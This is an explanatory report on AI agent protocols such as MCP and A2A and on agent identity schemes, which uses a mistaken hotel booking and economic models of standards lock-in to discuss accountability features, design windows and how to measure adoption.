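# Indicators that AI agent protocols and identity schemes are locking in

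## AI agents, the protocols they use, and what is still open to design

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions for a user or an organisation, such as calling a software tool or visiting a website. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent also deals with other people's software, so both sides need common rules for exchanging messages, called agent protocols. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) divides these into protocols that connect an agent to tools and data and protocols that connect agents to one another. The survey compares the situation to the early internet, when networks were incompatible because they did not yet share protocols such as TCP/IP and HTTP.

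Developers have a strong practical reason to share a protocol. Without one, every pairing of an agent product with a tool needs its own adapter, so ten products and fifty tools need 500 adapters. With one, each product and each tool needs a single adapter, for a total of 60. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a response to this problem. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and it is now the most widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), for messages between agents, and IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes the two as complements. Both protocols are now part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. MCP has been in its Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund for agent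 software, since December 2025.

A protocol can carry a message without identifying who sent it. An identity scheme is a technical method that lets others recognise and check an agent or its operator, the company or person that runs it. Several such schemes now compete, and much of their design is unsettled.

### What accountability would need

Suppose an employee asks her company's AI assistant to book two nights in Lisbon, refundable, for under €180 a night. She ends up with a non-refundable room for the wrong week. The hotel wants to keep the money, the employer wants it back, and somebody has to work out what happened. Five features would help:

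- attribution: the hotel can find out which operator's agent made the booking
- proof of delegation: someone can show what authority the employee gave the agent, and where it ended
- revocation: the employer can cancel the agent's credentials before it books another room
- records: the parties have logs that they can compare
- reporting: the hotel can tell someone who is able to act

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest treatment of such features. It defines "agent infrastructure" as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world. It compares training a model to behave to driver training, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. The paper gives infrastructure three functions: attribution, interaction and response.

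Attribution here covers identity binding, certification and agent IDs. Identity binding authenticates a legal person and links that person to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. Certificates contain claims about an agent, such as which tools it can reach or how much autonomy it has, and an issuer can revoke them. An agent ID identifies one running instance of an agent and could link any sub-agents it creates back to it. None of this requires public names, because a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it when there is a legal need, as internet providers do with subscriber details. Serious objections remain, since stored identities leak and less anonymity can deter whistleblowers.

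The interaction function includes "oversight layers", which let a person inspect and stop an agent's actions and can record that the user approved a purchase. The response function includes incident reporting and "rollbacks", which undo what an agent did.

These features depend on other parties to different degrees. Chan and colleagues point out that an oversight layer or a rollback helps its owner even if nobody else has one, while an agent ID is useless unless other parties recognise it. So the timing of standards matters most for attribution, delegation and revocation, and less for a company's own logs, which it can improve at any time.

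### The booking, step by step

| Point in the booking | Who is at each end | Protocol or scheme | Features most at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The assistant and a hotel-search service | MCP | Delegation, records |
| Message to another agent | The assistant and a travel firm's reservation agent | A2A | Attribution, records |
| Website visit | The reservation agent and the hotel's site | Web Bot Auth | Attribution |
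| Company login | The assistant and the employer's travel system | Company identity systems | Revocation |
| Payment | The reservation agent, a bank and the hotel | Card and bank systems | Delegation, reporting |

Other layers include AGENTS.md files, which give an agent standing instructions inside a project, and the AGNTCY and SLIM projects, which deal with finding agents and carrying their messages securely.

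The assistant begins by searching for hotels. In the MCP version of 28 July 2026, a tool call is one self-contained web request. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts this version as the fifth release. The request's headers give the protocol version, the type of operation and the name of the tool. The body holds the arguments (here the city and the dates) and the name and version of the calling software. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives an example in which the caller is "my-app", version 1.0. The hotel-search service therefore receives the program's name and version as reported by the program itself. The message does not identify the operator or the employee.

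A service can get more information by requiring authorization, which MCP leaves optional. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the service refuses the first request and points the assistant to an authorization server. The assistant opens a browser page, the employee approves a defined set of permissions, and the assistant receives a token to attach to every later request. The token works only for that service, which must reject tokens issued for other services and must not pass tokens on. These rules are sensible, since a compromised hotel-search service shouldn't be able to reuse her token at the payroll system, but they also mean that proof of her consent stays with the hotel-search service. Chan and colleagues noted the same limit in OAuth, the login standard MCP builds on, whose tokens cannot link an agent's activity across services or a sub-agent's activity to its parent.

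There is a further gap when the employee isn't present to give consent. On their roadmap, the Model Context Protocol maintainers write that authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", while the caller is increasingly a cloud program acting for someone who isn't there. That program may also create sub-agents that should have narrower authority than their parent. Existing services use pasted keys and long-lived tokens as workarounds. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) made agent identity one of five priority areas, but the working group that will design it was still forming, so nearly all of the design for delegation is still open.

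Standards for records are further along. The July release set the names of the fields that let engineers trace a call through every system it touches. But WorkOS (2026), which has an interest in the issue because it sells identity software, still lists the lack of standardized audit trails among the obstacles to large deployments. Traces used to find faults don't fill that gap, because an audit trail has to survive unaltered in case of a later dispute, such as one with a hotel.

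Next the assistant hands the job to a travel firm's reservation agent, much as in the trip-planning example in Agentic Portal's *What is A2A?*. The assistant fetches that agent's "agent card", a file at a fixed web address that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card's required fields include a name, a description, a version and a list of skills. The provider and any cryptographic signature are optional, so a valid card can omit who provides the agent.

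Once the two agents are in contact, they can work together without revealing their plans or tools. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this principle "opaque execution". A travel firm would like this because it keeps its supplier arrangements private. But Xiong and colleagues note that the same opacity makes it harder to verify what an agent did and to assign liability, and they expect serious use to need better audit trails than A2A alone guarantees. If the mistake happened here, the employer can check what its assistant asked for, provided it kept the message, but cannot see why the reservation agent chose the wrong week.

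The reservation agent then opens the hotel's own website to read the cancellation terms. The agent's internet address is weak evidence of who it is, since addresses change and many users can share one. Under Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, automated visitors sign their requests cryptographically. The site can check the signature itself or leave that to its content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers carry traffic for many websites and can filter it. A visitor that passes the check is a signed agent. The signature ties the request to whoever holds the signing key, usually the operator, but it doesn't identify the employee or show her €180 limit.

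A hotel could instead give agents a separate interface, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. One advantage is that the hotel could close this channel during an incident without locking out human guests. Chan and colleagues also warned that the chance to establish such channels might pass quickly, because agents that can handle ordinary web pages have less reason to use one.

The assistant must also enter the trip in the employer's travel system. If it uses the employee's login, the system will log her name and nobody will be able to tell later that an agent made the entry. Giving the agent its own credential fixes this and lets the company cancel that credential without suspending the employee's account. A key pasted into a settings file is much worse, because it keeps working until somebody remembers to revoke it. *MCP 2026–07–28* (Hurier, 2026) describes MCP's extension for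 enterprise-managed authorization as stable. The extension moves decisions about access from individual employees to the company.

Banks already have to know their customers, so by default an agent's purchase is attributable to the account holder. Banks can also reverse fraudulent transactions, and US law lets consumers dispute them. But the Lisbon booking wasn't fraud, because the employee did ask for a room, and an ordinary card payment records the amount and payee but not the instruction behind it. A broader right to undo agents' purchases would help her, but Chan and colleagues warn that merchants would struggle to predict demand if orders were reversed at erratic rates, and that users who could always reverse a purchase would watch their agents less carefully. For the second problem, Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms such as deductibles.

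A hotel might notice that a reservation agent keeps booking the wrong week. If the agent is anonymous, a report would give investigators little to go on, so reporting depends on attribution. A 2025 paper also found that existing AI incident schemes took reports only from humans, and that none committed governments or industry to respond.

### Three things that can settle, at different times

A design window is the period in which a standard's maintainers can still change its basic features without much difficulty or expense. Lock-in occurs when users keep a standard because switching is too difficult or expensive, even if a better one exists. Much of the difficulty comes from losing contact with everyone who doesn't switch.

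The text of a specification is the easiest of these things to observe. In July 2026, twenty months after launch, the Model Context Protocol maintainers removed the opening handshake and the session that earlier remote connections had relied on, so they did not yet regard the design as fixed. They hope not to make such basic changes again. In the same release, they promised at least twelve months between marking a feature as outdated and removing it, and said they expect developers to adopt later versions without rewriting their basic connection code.

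Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules new versions for each March and September, with the next due on 30 March 2027. The maintainers stop accepting new features two and a half months before a release. If the March release follows that pattern, a proposal on agent identity has to be final by about mid-January or wait until September. This schedule limits how quickly the protocol can be fixed, though missing one release hardly amounts to lock-in.

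Control over a protocol's specification can become fixed before its design does. A foundation may leave every technical question open while its membership, voting rules and list of maintainers become hard to change. Xiong and colleagues welcome AAIF because it brought versioning, conformance and change control into a neutral setting early. That seems right, but it also gives whoever holds influence at AAIF a say in every later fix to the protocols.

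There are also the habits of the CDNs, banks, platforms and corporate security teams that decide which agents get in. These habits can lag behind a specification for years. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks, lets any network claim a route to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took the site down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version of the protocol, which Chan and colleagues offer as a warning for agents.

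Habits can also form too early. The same paper gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them at all. One researcher found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Web Bot Auth is still a draft. If hotels get used to admitting any agent on their CDN's approved list, a better credential will later have to displace that list, whatever the finished standard requires.

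Much of this is voluntary, meaning a company can decline it without breaking the law. A measure is mandatory only if it has legal force, so a "must" in a technical specification doesn't make it mandatory. MCP's many "musts" on authorization, for example, apply only to those who choose to support authorization. Commercial pressure doesn't make a measure mandatory either. If a large CDN turned away unsigned agents, many operators could find signing unavoidable, but the law still wouldn't require it. Mandatory rules also depend on the voluntary work. A legislature could require booking agents to prove their delegation, but if no protocol has a place for the proof, the legislature must either wait for engineers to add one or choose a format itself.

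A closed window has benefits too. A hotel will pay for software that checks delegation only if the format will still be readable next year, and an agent ID that changed with every release would be of little use. The July changes forced anyone who had built on MCP's experimental feature for long-running tasks to migrate. Inertia also protects good features. If revocation is part of the required core when the window closes, an operator who dislikes it will find it hard to escape. Extensions can still add features later, but they are optional in MCP, so the operators with most to hide can leave them out.

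## Why a widely used standard becomes hard to change

Most standards become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call a network effect. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, described goods whose value to each user rises with the number of other users. The telephone is one example. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more useful to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it.

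The effect can also be indirect. A hotel-search service doesn't benefit directly when a rival adopts MCP, and may lose business. But each new service makes MCP more attractive to companies that build assistants, and each new assistant gives services another reason to support it. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of this literature, describes much the same pattern in payment cards. A shop would rather its competitors didn't take the card, but it needs them to, because otherwise few customers would carry it.

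### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a contest between two technologies, A and B, that improve as people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time, some preferring A and others B. At first they follow their own tastes, so market shares depend on who arrives early. Suppose B's keenest supporters initially value it at 4 more than A, and each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they choose. Once A is more than 40 adopters ahead, even those supporters choose A, so B gains no more adopters.

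Arthur concluded that the winning technology need not be the better one, and that nobody could predict the winner from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand. The adopters in his model consider only past choices. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a small early lead may matter even more if people also care about future users and use past success to guess which technology will win.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the best-known example. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. The layout had emerged from attempts to stop typebars from jamming, and engineers were already finding mechanisms that avoided the problem. Some rival machines had a more sensible keyboard. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

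David attributes the change to touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and used the QWERTY layout from the beginning. He names three conditions:

- technical interrelatedness: a typewriter is of little use to an office without a typist who knows its layout
- economies of scale: every QWERTY machine sold made QWERTY training more valuable, and every trained typist made the machines more valuable
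- quasi-irreversibility: a typist who had learned one layout could not cheaply learn another

Once typists had learned QWERTY, they could not easily change their habits, but makers of rival typewriters could change their keyboards cheaply, so the makers adapted to the typists. This sped up lock-in by making it easy for manufacturers to join QWERTY. Anyone who measures switching costs therefore has to identify who bears them and whether they are the costs of joining the dominant standard or of leaving it.

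### A model of the decision to move

A small model with invented numbers makes the problem easier to see. Suppose a new standard is better than the old one by q for each user, moving costs each user s, and contact with each fellow user is worth b. A user moves when:

q − s > b × (fellow users on the old standard − fellow users on the new one)

The left side is her gain from the better design minus what she pays to move, and the right side is the value of the contact she gives up.

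Suppose q = 4, s = 1 and b = 0.1, so that a user will move if she loses fewer than 30 contacts by doing so. With 20 users in all, a user who moves alone loses 19 contacts, worth 1.9, and gains 3, so she moves without consulting anyone. With 100 users, she would lose 9.9 by moving alone, so she stays unless at least 36 users, including her, move together. If 36 do, each has 35 contacts on the new standard instead of the 64 she would have had by staying, a loss of 29, which is just under the limit of 30. With 1,000 users, at least 486 have to move together.

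If everyone in the market of 100 moved to the new standard, the value of each user's contacts would rise from 9.9 to 12.9. But the 36 who move first would get only 6.5 each until the others followed. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden in any gradual transition. This can cause "excess inertia", in which users stay with the old standard even though moving would be better overall.

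Uncertainty about timing can be enough to stop users from moving to a new standard that all of them would welcome, because each wants to move slightly later than the rest. Farrell and Klemperer repeat two comparisons for this problem. Horses tied to one another don't wander far, because none can set off alone. Hungry penguins each prefer that another dives first, in case there is a predator in the water.

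An industry can also make the opposite mistake and move to a new standard when staying with the old one would be better overall. Suppose 30 companies have built on the old standard and can't afford to leave it, and 100 newcomers then choose the new one together. Compared with all the newcomers joining the old standard, each newcomer gains 1, for a total gain of 100. But each of the 30 companies misses out on 100 contacts worth a combined 10 to it, for a total loss of 300. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess momentum", and it is a good reason to be cautious about forcing an industry to change.

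The number of users alone doesn't show whether the design window is open. All four of these markets have 1,000 users:

| Value of each fellow user (b) | Improvement (q) | Cost of moving (s) | Users who must move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | More than 485 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 1 | More than 305 |
| 0.002 | 4 | 1 | One |
| 0.002 | 4 | 3 | More than 250 |

A low b would fit companies that use a protocol mainly between their own assistants and their own tools. Each could change its internal systems without worrying much about the other 999. A high b would fit companies whose agents deal mostly with strangers, where even a much better design has trouble spreading. Farrell and Klemperer mention a rule of thumb from Intel's Andy Grove that an incompatible improvement has to be "ten times better" to succeed. In the second row, even with a tenfold increase in q, more than 305 users would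 still have to switch together.

The number of separate decisions can matter more than the number of users. If five platforms each choose for 100 of the 1,000 users, they can agree to move 500 users to a new standard together, which is enough in every row of the table. Farrell and Klemperer argue that markets with at least one highly concentrated layer are less likely to get caught in a pure coordination trap, since a large player's move changes everyone else's incentives. They also show that when established users have already committed, excess inertia can't arise if all later adopters act as one group, but it becomes possible if they have to coordinate among themselves.

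A firm with a big installed base tends to resist compatibility with a smaller rival, because compatibility removes the advantage of its size. Commercial interests can also slow standards committees. Farrell and Klemperer cite evidence that proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took longer when participants had more patents or commercial interests at stake. One response is to agree on standards early, before those interests develop.

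### Little time and little knowledge

David (1987), in *Some New Standards for the Economics of Standardization in the Information Age*, concluded that governments have only narrow windows in which they can steer the choice of a standard at modest cost. In the model, for example, if a government pays the whole moving cost of 1, a lone mover's gain rises from 3 to 4. In a market of 35 users, this changes the outcome because she gives up 3.4 by moving. In a market of 1,000, the same payment only reduces the group that must move together from more than 485 users to more than 480, and it costs far more in total. This fits Arthur's finding that standard taxes and subsidies don't easily shift a market after lock-in.

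A mandate can still work at that stage because each user expects the others to comply. But it makes everyone incur s at once, including users for whom the switch isn't worthwhile. Farrell and Klemperer accept that an efficient coordinated switch may require compulsion, but warn that compulsion can easily produce an inefficient switch.

*The Social Control of Technology* (David Collingridge, 1980) describes a dilemma that also applies to standards. Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that change is slow and expensive. Nobody yet knows which kinds of dispute over delegation to agents will be common. A few years of hotel bookings gone wrong would show which ones are, but by then a great deal of software would have been written on the assumption that no proof of delegation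 exists.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For an agent protocol, this could mean reserving a place in each message for proof of delegation while leaving its format open. Doing this early takes little effort and makes it much easier to require such proof later. It would also preserve what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to choose later with better information. Farrell and Klemperer expect markets to undervalue this benefit because the people who would gain from waiting are mostly future users.

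### The case against worrying

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think economists have made too much of lock-in. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) reviews a series of their articles criticising both the QWERTY story and the broader theory behind it. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which switching to the Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that the technical evidence is mixed or weak, and that QWERTY's disadvantage may be only a few per cent. If that is right, it is sensible for trained typists to stay with QWERTY, as it would be for users in the model to stay if s were larger than q.

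Liebowitz and Margolis argue that bad standards should rarely waste a lot of money for long, because somebody can profit by organising the move to a better one. They also deny that the Betamax video format was better than VHS, and argue that the winners in computer software have generally been the products that reviewers rated highest.

In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in in laboratory markets and found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This counts against the idea that markets routinely get stuck with inferior products. It is weaker evidence about standards that companies have built on for years, because a laboratory session is too short for that dependence to develop.

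Later work on QWERTY supports both sides. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Kay tested stories about the layout's origins using probability theory and simple search experiments, and found strong support for David's arguments. But in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), he found that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to the needs and machines of their own settings. The two findings are compatible because a layout can suit the machines of the 1870s very well and still be in use after those machines are gone.

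Farrell and Klemperer point to people who have never learned to type. They have no old habits to unlearn, so if they still choose QWERTY, network effects must outweigh any advantage of the alternative layout. If typists spend a fifth of their working time typing and QWERTY slows them by 5 per cent, the network effect must be worth at least 1 per cent of their earnings. That is surprisingly large for keyboards, since most people use their own machine and can reprogram it. The calculation assumes that QWERTY is worse, which is the point in dispute, but it shows how a network effect that looks trivial could hold a standard in place.

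In Timothy Bresnahan's view, quality decided which software won only in "wide-open periods" and was necessary but not sufficient at other times. If he is right, the success of good products in some years does not prove that the market would accept a better one in every year.

The profit argument also fits accountability features badly. A typist who types faster keeps much of the benefit, but when an operator adopts proof of delegation, much of the benefit goes to the hotel, the employer and whoever has to settle the dispute. If the feature is worth 10 to them and 0.5 to the operator, who must pay 1 to add it, the operator won't add it even without network effects. An entrepreneur could in principle collect money from the hotels and pay the operators, but with thousands of each this would be hard to arrange. Farrell and Klemperer also note that when no company owns a standard, nobody can recover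 the cost of subsidising early adopters by charging later ones. So one can accept most of what Liebowitz and Margolis say about keyboards and still expect these features to arrive late or not at all.

### How adapters weaken lock-in

An adapter translates between two standards, so users of one can still reach users of the other. In the model, this means a mover loses less of the value of her contacts. If an adapter preserves 80 per cent of the value of each contact, a lone mover in the market of 100 gives up about 2 instead of 9.9, and she moves. In the market of 1,000, the adapter would need to preserve about 97 per cent for anyone to move alone.

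Supporting both standards at once, which economists call multi-homing, has a similar effect. Farrell and Klemperer give the example of households that kept a video recorder beside their new DVD player, which helped DVDs succeed although the early players couldn't record. A new standard can also be designed to work with existing equipment. The first colour television standard in the United States produced broadcasts that existing black-and-white sets could not show. After a brief trial, the regulator replaced it with a standard whose broadcasts those sets could show.

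An adapter works only if nobody blocks it. Each company wants an adapter that gives its own customers access to a rival's network, but not one that gives the rival's customers access to its own. A company can often block unwanted adapters by using its intellectual property rights, or by changing its interface frequently or in secret. Published specifications make blocking harder, though a company can still restrict access to its own service.

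Adapters can also make a transition easier to start but harder to finish. Suppose a user in the market of 100 has a switching cost of 5, which is more than the improvement is worth to her. Without an adapter, she moves once the other 99 have gone, because she has nobody left to deal with. With an adapter that preserves 97 per cent of each contact's value, she loses only about 0.3 by staying, so she never moves. If the new standard is meant to make operators accountable, the operators who never move may be those who most need it.

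An adapter can keep two systems communicating while dropping the accountability feature. Suppose an assistant making a booking sends proof of its delegated authority to a service on an older standard that has no field for it. The adapter has to discard the proof or put it in a field that the service doesn't read, and the booking still goes through. An adapter that preserves 97 per cent of commercial value could therefore lose all the evidence needed in a dispute, so a test of compatibility between protocols should check separately whether that evidence is preserved.

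### What an indicator should track

Based on the model, useful things to track are the size of the installed base, the strength of network effects, the difficulty and expense of switching, and the number of actors who could coordinate a switch. Each has leading indicators, which change while there is still time to act, and lagging indicators, which only confirm that the design window has closed.

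The QWERTY keyboard showed both leading and lagging indicators of lock-in. Touch typing on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s was a leading indicator, because typists learned skills they could not easily transfer to another layout. Rival manufacturers' adoption of QWERTY between 1895 and 1905 was a lagging indicator. An observer in 1888 would probably have learned more about lock-in from the typing schools than from sales figures.

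| What to track | Leading signs | Lagging signs |
|---|---|---|
| Installed base | New users become few compared with existing ones | Total users reach a very high level |
| Network effects | Companies stop supporting a second protocol | One protocol has nearly the whole market |
| Cost of moving | Contracts, training and security rules begin to require one design | Companies report expensive migrations |
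| Actors who could coordinate | Decisions spread from a few platforms to many separate companies | A widely supported change fails because nobody will go first |

Total user numbers lag because they record past choices. Growth is more informative, since newcomers don't have to switch from another standard. Suppose an old standard has 100 users, with q = 4, s = 1 and b = 0.1. Once 70 newcomers have chosen the new standard, each of the 100 gains by following them, even if no other existing user does. Until existing users follow, the newcomers are worse off than if they had joined the old standard, so they need to expect that others will switch. A market that gains 70 users a year can still move to a new standard in this way, while one that gains five probably can't. Fast growth also brings lock-in sooner if the newcomers all choose the old standard.

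A large market share doesn't prove lock-in, because a protocol may have most of the market because it is good, and its users might leave tomorrow for something better. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* proposes measuring the role of indirect network effects by comparing expected concentration with the concentration a model predicts without them. This is the right comparison, but it needs a reliable model of how people choose, which would be difficult to build for protocols as young as MCP and A2A.

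The difficulty of switching standards is easiest to judge after someone has switched, when it is of limited use as a warning. Commitments to a standard are an earlier sign. When a bank writes a particular credential format into its security rules, or a large buyer writes one into its contracts, that format becomes harder to abandon before most suppliers have written any code for it.

The number of actors is harder to interpret than the other measures because having few of them can make a standard either easier or harder to change. If five companies control most of the traffic, they can agree on a change quickly, but they can also refuse it. A count of companies should therefore include evidence of what those companies want, such as their votes on earlier proposals or whether they have already built the feature for their own use.

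Expectations can shift before the other indicators do. David Dranove and Neil Gandal found, in a study cited by Farrell and Klemperer, that the announcement alone of a competing video format, DIVX, delayed the adoption of DVDs. Announcements by large AI companies and CDNs therefore deserve attention, although they are easy to make and abandon. Regulators should also be careful with their own announcements, because in a market where people try to join the likely winner, an official report that one protocol has nearly won could help it win.

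## Counting adoption: downloads, servers and clients

Measuring growth requires counting the same thing in the same way at least twice. Published adoption figures for MCP rarely allow this, because they cover a mix of downloads, servers, tools, supporting applications and calls, and the definitions often change from one announcement to the next.

### Package downloads

The most quoted figure counts downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code for building on the protocol. Developers get them from public registries, mainly npm for TypeScript and PyPI for Python, and the registries count every download. Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, reported over 97 million downloads a month on 9 December 2025. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* specifies that the figure covers the Python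 and TypeScript SDKs.

Later pages often repeat the number with a newer date. Doolpa's *Model Context Protocol Hits 97 Million Monthly Downloads (March 2026)* dates it to March, and gentic news's *MCP Hits 10K Servers, 97M Monthly SDK Downloads by May 2026* dates it to May. A plot of all three dates would show no growth for five months and then a fourfold jump by late July.

Newer first-hand counts come from Anthropic, from the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) and from Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*:

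| Date | Downloads a month | SDKs covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 90 million | Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust, Ruby | Soria Parra and Delimarsky |
| 9 December 2025 | Over 97 million | Python, TypeScript | Soria Parra |
| 28 July 2026 | Over 400 million | Not specified | Anthropic |
| 28 July 2026 | Close to 500 million | TypeScript, Python, Go, C# | Model Context Protocol Blog |
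| 23 November 2026 | Over 700 million | Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust, Ruby | Soria Parra and Delimarsky |

Only the two November counts come from a single series. They imply an almost eightfold rise in a year, or a doubling about every four months. Even this series isn't perfectly consistent, because it includes C# and Rust only where monthly data exist.

Downloads overstate the number of users because much software fetches packages automatically. A team whose test system reinstalls everything 50 times a day generates about 1,500 downloads a month, so fewer than 470,000 such teams could account for all 700 million. An agent that starts on a fresh cloud machine for each job may also download the same package each time. As more agents work this way, downloads can rise without any new users.

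Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, notes that registry figures also exclude cached copies, private mirrors and code taken directly from its source. They miss remotely run servers too, since the user has nothing to install. Stein therefore uses downloads to compare tools, and warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

### Why server counts differ sevenfold

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. The December 2025 announcements reported more than 10,000 active public servers, while Stein found 73,338 potential servers by February 2026. Most of the gap is due to Stein counting potential servers rather than only active ones.

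Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects with "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or readme file and at least one star (a user's bookmark). Stein added entries from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, removed duplicates, and used a language model to filter out documentation and unrelated code. Servers also had to describe their tools clearly. That left 19,388 servers, about twice the project's December figure. The rest of the difference may come from the word "active", which neither announcement defines.

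*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) uses the unfiltered number, observing that MCP reached over 70,000 potential servers in about 15 months, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. The verified count would make this comparison fairer, but the units would still differ, because a host is a connected computer, while a server on GitHub is code that thousands of computers might run, or none.

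Stein's count also includes abandoned servers, because the study did not track servers after recording them. Servers are also getting easier to write, with Stein detecting AI assistance in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. A developer who spent little time on a server has little reason to defend the protocol, so each new server is now weaker evidence of commitment.

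AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* shows how unevenly MCP servers are used. On 5 December 2026, it listed 78,140 servers, mostly from the official MCP registry. It had install counts for only 24,806 of them, which together had about 99 million installs in 30 days. Ten listings accounted for about 64 million of those. The site is little known, but the pattern is plausible, and it means thousands of servers could disappear with hardly any effect on use.

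A company's own directory is a narrower count, though its definition can change too. Claude's directory had over 75 entries in December 2025 and over 950 in July 2026. ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put the number of MCP connectors for Claude above 10,000. The tenfold rise in four months probably comes partly from a looser definition.

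Tool counts can mislead too, because a developer can offer one function as a single tool or split it into six. Stein's 19,388 servers offered 177,436 tools, about nine each. But tools show what agents can do. Stein divided them into tools that read information, tools that analyse it and "action" tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download data. Among these, action tools rose from 27 per cent of use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Proof of delegation matters more for action tools than for a weather lookup, so the need for it is growing along with the installed base.

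The nearest equivalent for A2A would be a count of agent cards, which a web crawler could collect from their fixed addresses. The count would include demonstrations that nobody uses and miss agents inside company networks. Bucknall and colleagues chose MCP as their running example because it offers more evidence than A2A or other agent protocols. Claims about whether A2A has locked in therefore need more caution than claims about MCP.

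### Supporting applications and actual calls

A client is the application on the agent's side of an MCP connection. By December 2025, MCP clients included ChatGPT, Claude, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code. Lists of clients come from vendors' announcements. They fill up early, and once they include every major assistant, they can't show further growth.

Client counts also don't distinguish partial from full support. In December 2025, Soria Parra counted ChatGPT among the applications with "first-class" support. But the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was still bringing full support to ChatGPT, including tools that take actions.

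Calls are the closest measure of use, but only the companies that handle them can count them. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから* reports that Claude processed over 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP-compatible connections as of the first quarter of 2026. For ChatGPT, the Agentic AI Foundation reports only relative growth, with calls in August at 98 times their January level after more than doubling that month. Part of that rise must reflect OpenAI's expansion of the feature. Without the January count, outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT's total is above or below Claude's.

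One request can produce many calls. An assistant asked to prepare for a meeting may check a calendar, recent messages, emails and shared documents, so calls can rise because tasks get longer. Call volumes also differ greatly between services. Sentry (2025), an error-tracking software company, said its MCP server had passed 30 million requests a month soon after launch. A year later Resend, an email service, passed one million calls in a month.

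Public counts can miss important servers that companies run internally. Pinterest's MCP tools handle about 66,000 uses a month, according to ITmedia's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, and the company estimates that they save 7,000 hours of work, which would be over six minutes per use.

Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers monitor their systems, says agents make nearly 20 per cent of its monthly interactive queries. This share is more informative than a raw count because it compares agents' activity with people's. A better measure of lock-in would be the proportion of agents' calls that go through MCP when another route is available.

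### Fitting an S-shaped curve

New technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new adopters. The standard formula for this is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N is the level of adoption at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling. An analyst fits the curve by finding the K, r and t₀ that bring it closest to the observed counts. If the fit is good, N/K shows how much of the eventual growth has already happened, which would be very useful to a regulator who wants to act before the design window closes.

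Early data contain almost no information about the ceiling, K. On a logistic curve, growth as a share of the current level, N, equals r × (1 − N/K), where r is the initial growth rate. At 5 per cent of the ceiling, growth is still at 95 per cent of its initial rate, and ordinary noise easily hides so small a drop. The slowdown is easy to see by the time adoption reaches half the ceiling, because the growth rate has halved.

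MCP's downloads illustrate this. Suppose the level was 90 million in November 2025 and 700 million a year later. The ceiling then depends on the level in July 2026:

| July level used in the fit | Ceiling | Share of the ceiling reached by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 353 million | None (steady exponential growth) | Not defined |
| 400 million | About 1.5 billion | About 45 per cent |
| 480 million | About 0.9 billion | About 80 per cent |

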